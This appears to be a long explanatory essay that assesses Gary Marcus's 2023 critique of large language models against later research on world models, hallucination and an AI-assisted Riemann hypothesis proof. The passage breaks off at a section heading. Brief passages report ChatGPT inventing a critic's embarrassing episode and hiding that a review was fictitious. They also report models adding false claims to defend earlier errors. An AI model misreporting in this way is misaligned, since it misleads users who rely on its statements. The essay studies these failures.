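# Gary Marcus on The Ezra Klein Show, January 2023: his case against large language models and how it has held up

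## The interview, its argument and its reception

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT. On January 6, 2023, he explained his objections to the journalist Ezra Klein in *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*, an episode of Klein's New York Times Opinion podcast, The Ezra Klein Show. Marcus argued that these systems recombine text without understanding it and have no conception of truth, and that they would make misinformation almost free to produce. The first long rebuttal appeared the next day, and Marcus was still answering it almost two years later.

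### The setting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five weeks before the episode. Anyone could type in a request and get a fluent answer for free. The show's notes for the interview mention screenshots that were circulating at the time, such as one of ChatGPT explaining Marx's theory of surplus value in the style of a Taylor Swift song. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, noted predictions from early December that the chatbot would take over internet search and destroy the teaching of writing. Klein said he wanted to give skepticism a hearing amid the hype.

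Marcus had long made this kind of argument. He took his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, studying why children say "goed" and "breaked", errors that bear on whether the mind works by rules or by association. In his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks alone could not explain human thought and that a theory of the mind also had to include symbol manipulation. By 2023 he was an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He had also founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016, and had written *Rebooting AI* (2019), on how to build systems that people could trust, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

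In *A skeptical take on the AI revolution*, the biologist Deric Bownds (2023) published abridged excerpts from the conversation and introduced Marcus as someone who thinks artificial intelligence is both possible and desirable. Marcus objected to how it was being developed and wanted money to go into other approaches. He has long favored neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules, code or logic.

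### How ChatGPT learned to answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might follow. An algorithm then compares this prediction with what actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text.

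Marcus calls next-word prediction "autocomplete". In a conversation that The New Republic published, one speaker described it as working out which words tend to go together in what people have written on the internet. The speaker added that ChatGPT's answers to factual questions were true more than half the time.

A network with only this training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write example answers and compare pairs of the LLM's answers. A separate network learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and further training pushes the LLM toward answers that this network rates highly. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this stage used less than 2% of the computation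 that the original training took, plus some tens of thousands of human labels and demonstrations. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and his critics is about how much this stage changes the LLM.

### The argument

Marcus did not lay out his case to Klein as a sequence, but its parts lean on one another in roughly this order:

1. An LLM is "the king of pastiche": it joins pieces of text, and paraphrases of pieces, without knowing what they mean. It lacks a world model, an internal representation of things and their relations that a system can update and draw conclusions from.
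2. Scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computation without changing the method, will not supply what is missing. Bigger models get closer to the sound of language, in Marcus's view, without making much progress on truth.
3. With no world model to check a sentence against, the systems "have no conception of truth". They sometimes land on it and sometimes miss, and everything they write is bullshit in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: speech without regard to whether it is true.
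4. Text of this kind costs almost nothing, so people who want to mislead others will turn it out in quantities that nobody can monitor. Readers will then struggle to tell truth from bullshit, and public life will suffer for it.

The first three claims are closely connected. If LLMs do form world models, Marcus loses his reason for the second and third, although a system could represent the world quite well and still write falsehoods. The fourth claim depends less on the others. A propagandist needs cheap, fluent text, and a system that could tell true from false perfectly would still write lies on request. Marcus could therefore be wrong about how the systems work and still be right about the flood of misinformation, or the reverse.

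Klein supplied some of the argument himself. He brought in Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the liar, who has to know the truth to avoid it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't need to know it. He also said it unnerved him that the cost of bullshit was falling to zero while the cost of accurate information stayed the same. "It's exactly right", Marcus replied. But Klein also pushed back, asking whether people are kings of pastiche too, since much of what anyone says about an unfamiliar subject recasts things they have read or heard. The rest of the conversation, as Bownds summarizes it, covered advertising, the bland answers that ChatGPT's guardrails produced, and the possibility of eventually combining neural networks with symbols and rules.

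### The thread and the reply

On January 7, Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and paying OpenAI customer, posted a long Twitter thread about the episode. He said he was a longtime fan of Klein's and had been excited for the episode, but grew frustrated as he listened. His main criticism was that Marcus's knowledge of LLMs was "two generations out of date". Marcus later called the thread scathing and wildly popular, and said it had nearly 700,000 views.

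Labenz's objections covered most of the interview. He wrote that the leading laboratories had already moved beyond scaling alone, that ChatGPT was usually right when people used it in earnest, and that the same fall in cost would make expertise cheap as well as bullshit. He was also more optimistic than Marcus about detecting machine-written text, and pointed out that AI companies were charging for their models rather than relying on advertising. He agreed that zero-cost bullshit was a real problem and that Marcus's description had been accurate in 2020, perhaps even in 2021. Both men, it seems, could have accepted "autocomplete" as a fair word for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but they disagreed about whether RLHF had since turned language models into something else.

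Klein made one of the disputed remarks, that ChatGPT's output has "no real relationship to the truth". Marcus listed it among the statements Labenz had attacked when he looked back on the thread, but he also attributed it to Klein in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* in March 2025.

Marcus answered Labenz at the end of November 2024, in a Substack essay for ChatGPT's second birthday. He recommended rereading the whole interview and argued that the problems he had described to Klein remained. He focused mainly on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. He recalled that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, had offered in September 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would fall to the rate of human experts within months. More than a year later, Marcus wrote, hallucinations persisted, even though the industry had tried more scaling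 and giving models documents to look things up in, and Apple had even put the words "do not hallucinate" into its instructions to a model.

He also gave a new example, in which a user asked ChatGPT for a negative review of the film *Wicked* and got one, although the chatbot had not seen the film. Marcus thought a trustworthy system would have declined. This criticism is weak, since asking a chatbot for a film review more or less means asking it to make one up. It is harder to excuse that ChatGPT then invented an embarrassing episode in the career of a real critic, Mark Kermode, and did not admit that the review in question was fictitious until the user asked for a link.

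An example like this shows that hallucinations still happened in late 2024, but not how often. Marcus is inconsistent about their frequency in the essay. He wrote that Labenz and the industry's investors had expected hallucinations to recede and that "They didn't", but later conceded that they "may have declined". Frequency is what matters for Labenz's claim, because he had described steady progress toward human reliability and had never said that the errors were about to vanish.

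### Klein's later view

In 2023 Klein's view was close to Marcus's, and he found much of what LLMs wrote "surprisingly hollow". By March 4, 2025, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he was telling listeners that people in AI laboratories and former White House officials kept calling him to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task, was only a couple of years off and the country was not ready. His guest was Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former top adviser on AI. Three days later Klein recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), an interview about his new book in which he also discussed how the federal government might prepare for AGI.

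Marcus wrote in response, "I miss the old Ezra." He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero and complained that Klein had offered little reason for his change of mind beyond the word of people in industry and government and one good experience with Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches. The complaint is fair for that episode. Insiders' reports are evidence, but many of these insiders had a financial or reputational stake in the answer. The exchange stayed friendly. Klein emailed Marcus to say that he might have misread one of Buchanan's remarks, and Marcus published the correction and offered to return to the show.

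In a 2025 Times column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *How GPT-5 surprised me*, Klein noted that most commentators considered OpenAI's new model a dud, while he was "filled with wonder and nerves". He expected AI to keep improving but did not claim to know how far or how fast, and he was quite skeptical of scenarios in which humanity soon loses control. *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*, a German newsletter post, quotes him as saying that he had never doubted AI's eventual possibilities, but that for years it had been like an intern who needed oversight. He wrote that better models had then made it part of his day over six months, as search engines had become earlier.

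Klein changed his estimate of how useful the systems are and how soon much stronger ones might arrive. That is not a retraction of what he said in 2023, because someone can use ChatGPT every day and still believe that it has no regard for truth.

Klein has kept inviting guests who disagree with one another. In the fall of 2026 he interviewed David Robinson, who had led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation and had just resigned, calling for government regulation. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, found the conversation edifying but thought he heard some of the industry's assumptions in how both men talked about "intelligence". On October 9, in the episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), Klein interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for society to handle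 it the same way.

### A dispute over Marcus's forecasts

People who cite the interview for or against Marcus often have his wider record as a forecaster in mind, and that record is also contested. The sharpest dispute is over seven predictions he made for 2024, which came after the interview and do not test anything he told Klein. Marcus claimed all seven were right and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite, judged which looked more correct in hindsight, and gave Marcus a total of 3.25 out of seven.

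| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | He counted more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models appeared that year |
| Price wars | 1 | True enough |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, leaning true |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
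| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest in US history |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Large profits, above all at the chipmaker Nvidia, and few winners |

Marcus called the scoring uncharitable and biased. He said he had predicted too few models, but had done so when very few existed and the idea that they would become common surprised people. He did not count the many companies that had tried AI as having adopted it. The zero for his second prediction annoyed him most. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick when almost everyone thought it was imminent, and it had not been released by the end of 2024.

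Forecasting markets partly support him on this. In January 2024, one gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive that year. But Habryka was judging the words before the parenthesis, which ruled out a major advance. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, its first models with reasoning training, which rewards a model for long chains of steps that end in a verifiably correct answer. He considered this the biggest advance in years, though several people in the discussion thought reasoning models a minor matter. The prediction made two claims, and Marcus was right about the one that named GPT-5. Even full credit for both would raise Habryka's total only to 4.25, and Habryka himself said that a case for four, or at a stretch five, would not be crazy. Marcus did not want to argue over single points, but said he would gladly respond to a balanced study of his predictions going back to an article he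 published in 1998.

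## Whether predicting text can produce understanding

### The pastiche claim

Marcus explained to Klein roughly how "the king of pastiche" works. The system starts from a pattern it has encountered, in which A comes before B. It finds substitutes that resemble A and B, paraphrases where necessary, and puts them together in the same order. To write a song about surplus value in the style of Taylor Swift, it would use the verses and chorus as the pattern and fill it with Marx's vocabulary. In the clips that Bownds published, Marcus says the system produces both cool poems and errors because it "doesn't really fully understand what connects A and B".

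Marcus offered this only "to a first approximation". Taken literally, it is wrong, because a trained LLM has only its parameters and no store of passages to cut from. The important question is whether training has given those parameters an enormous list of correlations between words or something closer to a description of what the words are about. Marcus thought the list was more likely.

Klein objected that people are kings of pastiche too, and gave the Buddhist concept of emptiness as an example. He said he didn't really understand it, so his answer would mostly average out other people's. Marcus replied that averaging is not pastiche, and that for many subjects, though "not all of them", a person has an internal model of something in the world. For example, he said he was building a model of Klein and his interests, and updating it as they talked. Marcus more or less concedes the example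 of emptiness, where Klein had only text to go on. On this account, people differ from LLMs because they have a model behind their words much of the time, while LLMs never do.

Marcus had a version of this argument in 2022 with the blogger Scott Alexander. Marcus had published questions that GPT-3 got wrong and took the mistakes as a sign that it lacked a world model. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. The man would not say what color the bears there were, because he had only ever seen black ones. Alexander thought people have world models in a loose sense, as messy patterns of thought that approximate a clean model when they work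 well. He gave roughly even odds that a large enough network could develop a world model in the same way.

Marcus answered in a footnote to *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Luria's peasants matter only if the aim is to copy people exactly. He argued that a better aim is a machine that does well where people do badly, and that nobody should get to claim AGI by building one that makes arithmetic mistakes. That is a reasonable view of the goal, but Alexander was arguing about evidence. If a child can fail these questions and still have a model of the world, then failing them doesn't show that GPT-3 had none. A single such child is enough for that argument. Wrong answers alone can't settle the matter, and several groups of researchers have looked for better tests.

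### Othello, taxis and planets

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2022), which appeared three months before the interview, reported an experiment with Othello, a game on 64 squares in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The researchers trained a small GPT network from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, with no description of a board, colors or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible.

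They then trained a probe, a small second network that receives the first network's internal activity, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can show that a network contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the network's activity mid-calculation until the probe's reading of the board changed by one square, then checked which moves the network predicted. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where a system that only joined remembered fragments would have had none to draw on. Yuan and Søgaard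 (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) provided the best evidence on Marcus's side in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random routes. Each network gave valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

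But two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, and the networks often allowed different ones. A true map would score 1 on this test, while the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The map that the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The weakness also showed when the researchers forced detours. Forcing the shortest-path network off its chosen turn 1% of the time cut its share of valid routes from 99% to under 70%.

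Vafa and colleagues tried the same idea on full-size LLMs, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it usually gave inconsistent answers about what could follow, scoring 0.21 for consistency.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk taxi network and found a good map. For the previous two years, the taxi result had looked like a clear case of good answers with no coherent model behind them. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity that the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten. When they changed the encoded position to a different corner, the network generally chose the right next turn from there. The network also tracked the direction of the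 destination.

The network failed to keep track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and late in a long ride, when the destination is still far off, the signal for the current corner weakens and the signal for a wrong corner can override it. Strengthening the right signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the same-corner test from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of location therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it. This explanation does not extend to the networks that learned from shortest routes. In one of them, only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard.

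The design of the network also mattered in experiments with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network that predicted orbits accurately, then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. Its forces followed no sensible law of gravity, and the law they implied changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, entered positions as continuous numbers instead of separate tokens, added noise during training, and limited the network's input to the most recent positions. After the first two changes the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, and after the third it used forces, as Newton had. Marcus had told Klein that the brain has some 150 carefully structured areas, while OpenAI's networks were relatively unstructured. Here a little added structure did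 make the difference, although none of it contained anything about gravity.

Marcus's statement to Klein that the systems "don't have those models of the world" is therefore too strong as a claim about prediction. Training a network on sequences can produce an internal model that the network then uses, and the Othello evidence for this was already public when he spoke. He was right that accurate output doesn't guarantee such a model. The Othello results don't show what ChatGPT represented about medicine or politics in 2022, and GPT-4's performance on the seating puzzles suggests that any model it had was patchy.

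### Bigger, or different

Marcus also told Klein that it was "mysticism" to expect general intelligence from making the same systems bigger and training them on more data. Someone can believe this and still expect LLMs to get much better by other means, so it is not a prediction that LLMs as a family were about to stall. But Marcus did lean toward that prediction at times. In 2022 he defended his earlier essay, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", as basically accurate, and he told Klein that truthfulness was not improving much.

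Labenz thought the charge of mysticism was aimed at something the laboratories no longer did. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Further training had done more for users than a hundredfold increase in size. Marcus was therefore wrong about what OpenAI was doing at the time, but the result also helps his case, because it suggests that size alone was not giving people what they wanted. The tests also measured which answers people preferred, and those answers were not necessarily true.

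Reasoning training, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, moved models further from autocomplete. RLHF rewards answers that people like, but in reasoning training a program checks the final answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce the sequences of steps that led to correct ones. Over many rounds, this favors habits such as rechecking a step or dropping an approach that isn't working, whether or not they are common in human text. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is no longer trained only to resemble human writing.

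In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outside estimates of the computation used had usually been too high. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but his view is far from "scale is all you need", the slogan that Marcus was attacking.

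In 2022 Marcus promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger" could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody ran that experiment, because the laboratories added other features at every step. His estimate that scaling the existing kinds of network had less than a 20% chance of reaching AGI therefore remains untested.

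Progress did not stall. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns, and that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He may be right, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the testing organization METR, described fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. If increasing model size has brought smaller gains, other improvements have more than made up for it.

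### From multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the hardest case for Marcus, partly because his claims about it were so specific. In *Math is hard*, nine months after the interview, Marcus (2023) examined MathGLM, a network with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT and 100% for a pocket calculator, and its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Marcus concluded that the network was generalizing from similar problems in its training data and would never learn the multiplication algorithm itself. He thought a hybrid might work, but "LLMs on their own remain stuck."

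This is a persuasive reading of MathGLM's scores, but it failed badly as a forecast about LLMs and mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the release might be the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The manuscripts contained several hundred results on open problems, most of them from a single prompt, according to press reports summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

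Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's LLM, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean's community certified it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that a week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035.

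Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalize from it. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the AI for months, that the work relied on the proof assistant Lean and its library mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formalized mathematics, and that few fields outside mathematics allow this kind of checking. The result reminded him of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else.

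He is right about the guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude tried the hypothesis and failed, but produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described that result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Alpöge says he chose the approach for the successful attempt, which was to take two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and find the right analogous situation for the real problem. But human guidance can't be the general explanation, given what OpenAI's model did in October with single prompts.

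Marcus's point about Lean conflates finding a proof with checking one. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes what Claude contributed once the direction was set. The proof is based on an older argument for a related hypothesis, which relies on counting some points several times. This repeated counting has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The conversation had led to the idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed that, for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain's length should be about the square root of X. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

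Lean does not come up with steps like that. The ideas came from Alpöge and the LLM. According to Torres, the checks covered whether the formal statement matched the hypothesis, whether the code compiled, whether it proved the statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. In August, too, Claude had already made its finding, and Anthropic's mathematicians were examining it while Claude and another employee wrote the Lean version. Lean was still important, because nobody could have trusted so long an argument without it, and it may well have caught errors that would have made the project fail.

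Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof contained no new techniques or concepts, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's statement. He complained about the proof's length too, but relied on a page count that Alpöge called a joke the following day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the true figure was about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long to read, so his complaint about length holds.

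The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers, as Alexander pointed out in 2022, whereas Claude is a general-purpose LLM. Marcus's point about checking does hold up, and he can fairly say that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, largely agrees about where these methods work. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because improvements to AI can be tested.

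The proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so in a sense it recombines what others wrote. If that makes it pastiche, so is much of what mathematicians do, which was Klein's original objection. Marcus's complaint was that the system doesn't understand what connects A and B, but a proof consists of such connections, and in this one they hold at every step.

### Was the remedy right?

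A proof produced by an LLM and a logic checker working together seems at first to support the alternative Marcus proposed. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he gave a 90% chance that AI would need a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be part of it. He said that using an LLM as only one component of a larger architecture would count, for example one with a memory of symbolic propositions that the system can read and write. Claude with Lean and mathlib comes close to that description, since mathlib is a store of formal propositions and Claude can add new ones in the same language. Marcus deserves some credit, because he had said that a hybrid might succeed at mathematics and one did.

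Marcus had argued for a different division of labor. *Math is hard* said that neural networks never reach abstractions and that rules or code would have to supply them. In Alpöge's account, the neural network did much of the abstract thinking, and the symbolic part certified it. Marcus's critics didn't think LLMs should work alone either. Labenz recommended in his thread that LLMs write code to do mathematics and let a computer run it, and that they use a physics simulator to answer questions about physics. Both he and Marcus would have expected an LLM to do well with tools.

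Marcus complained in 2022 that Alexander's phrase "deep-learning-based" was too vague to bet on, because it would cover a system in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. "Neurosymbolic" has the same problem if it covers any neural network with a proof checker attached.

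## Whether the systems can tell true from false

### Lying and bullshit

In the passage of *On Bullshit* that Klein read out, Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit. A counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing, but it is flawed because of how it was made. Bullshit can likewise be true, because its only defining feature is indifference to the truth.

Klein thought this fitted ChatGPT, whose answers look like explanations whether or not they have any substance. Marcus agreed because, he argued, the systems repeat things other people have said while "trying to maximize the probability of that". If that is all they do, the criticism still applies even if they score well on a quiz, because truth played no part in producing the answers.

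Marcus also said that the systems "have no conception of truth". This is a different charge from bullshitting, because Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth and not care about it. So an LLM could contain a lot of information about what is true and still bullshit.

Two more of his claims can be tested. He said the field was "not actually making that much progress on truth". He also said it was no use opening a session with "please only say true statements in what follows", because ChatGPT wouldn't understand the request and couldn't obey it.

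### Looking for truth inside a model

A month before the interview, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a signal of truth in the internal activity of LLMs. They answered each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version was right. They recorded the LLM's activity as it processed each version, then trained a probe to turn that activity into a probability that the statement was true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

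Nobody told the probe which answers were right. Its training minimized the sum of two quantities:

- (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation;
- the square of the smaller probability, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

The probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers. Labenz cited this work in his thread as a first step toward checking models when people can't easily judge their answers.

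The method has a serious weakness, because many things besides truth flip when "Yes" becomes "No". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency condition. In one experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping the activity by such distracting features and evening out the differences between groups before training the probe. This improved accuracy, but it can't separate the LLM's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is imitating.

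*HIDE and Seek* (2025) has a more modest aim. It measures how strongly a model's representation of its answer is connected to its representation of the prompt, and treats a weak connection as a sign of hallucination. The method therefore looks for ungrounded answers, which are closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to falsehoods.

Asking a model about its own claims can also expose mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got wrong. The models then produced further false claims to support the wrong answers they had already given. When checked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

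This is a very good illustration of bullshit, but it also counts against the claim that the models have "no conception of truth", since they could often distinguish true from false. Information about truth affects an answer only if the rest of the network uses it, and training makes the network use it only where that improves its results in training. Predicting an encyclopedia requires an LLM to track what is true, while predicting a crank's blog requires it to track what the crank believes. Much therefore depends on what later training rewards. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, so truth helps shape what the system writes, at least in mathematics and code. Marcus's charge of bullshit no longer fits there, because Frankfurt's standard is about how a thing was made.

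### Progress since TruthfulQA

In the interview Marcus praised TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. People answered 94% of them truthfully, compared with 58% for the best version of GPT-3. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. This result strongly supports Marcus's remark that making the systems bigger doesn't make them truthful.

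Labenz replied that Marcus was "just wrong" about progress. Wrong answers aren't useful, so people rate them lower, and RLHF gradually makes the model more truthful, although it teaches other values too. OpenAI had already published evidence for this in March 2022, ten months before Marcus spoke. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA's questions about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing a text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Marcus was right about size, but OpenAI had already made progress by other means.

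The trouble with Labenz's argument is that raters can reward only the truths they recognize. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) credit RLHF and similar methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A careful rater can spot those, but can't tell an invented birthday from a real one just by reading it. The paper also reprints OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterward. That is awkward for Labenz, but also for Marcus, because the plain autocomplete version's confidence was the better guide to its accuracy.

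### Why models guess

Kalai and three colleagues, two of them also at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to both stages of training. For the first stage, in which an LLM learns to predict the next word, they compare generating statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. They prove that, apart from some usually small corrections, the LLM's error rate after this stage is at least twice the rate at which it would missort statements. LLMs rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that make the sorting easy. Birthdays follow no pattern, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the LLM should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in that text is true.

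Marcus told Klein that "auto complete just gives you bullshit". Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since they blame hallucination on fitting a model to the distribution of text. But they think it matters no more that a model produces one word at a time than that human speakers do. Marcus wrote in 2024 that such problems "appear to be inherent with the technology". Kalai and colleagues don't accept that hallucination is inevitable, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

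Later training could teach an LLM to say "I don't know" more often, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than "I don't know".

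Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with confidence p expects p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. At 80% it expects to gain 0.2 points, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6, so it should decline. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is a slip, because by its own formula 2 corresponds to 67%.)

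Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two small models on short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The last row applies the 3-point penalty to OpenAI's figures.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined to answer | 1 | 52 |
| Points with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points with a 3-point penalty | −201 | −56 |

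The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many false statements as the newer model, which declined to answer far more often. With the penalty for false answers, a program that always said "I don't know" would outscore both models.

A chatbot can also look worse because it answers more often. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests leading chatbots with false claims from the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of prompts that drew a false claim from the chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. By NewsGuard's count, the share they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero over the same year, while the share they correctly debunked rose from 51% to 65%. Even among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%,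 so greater willingness to answer doesn't fully explain the increase. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a different test from August 2026, found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

### "Only say true things"

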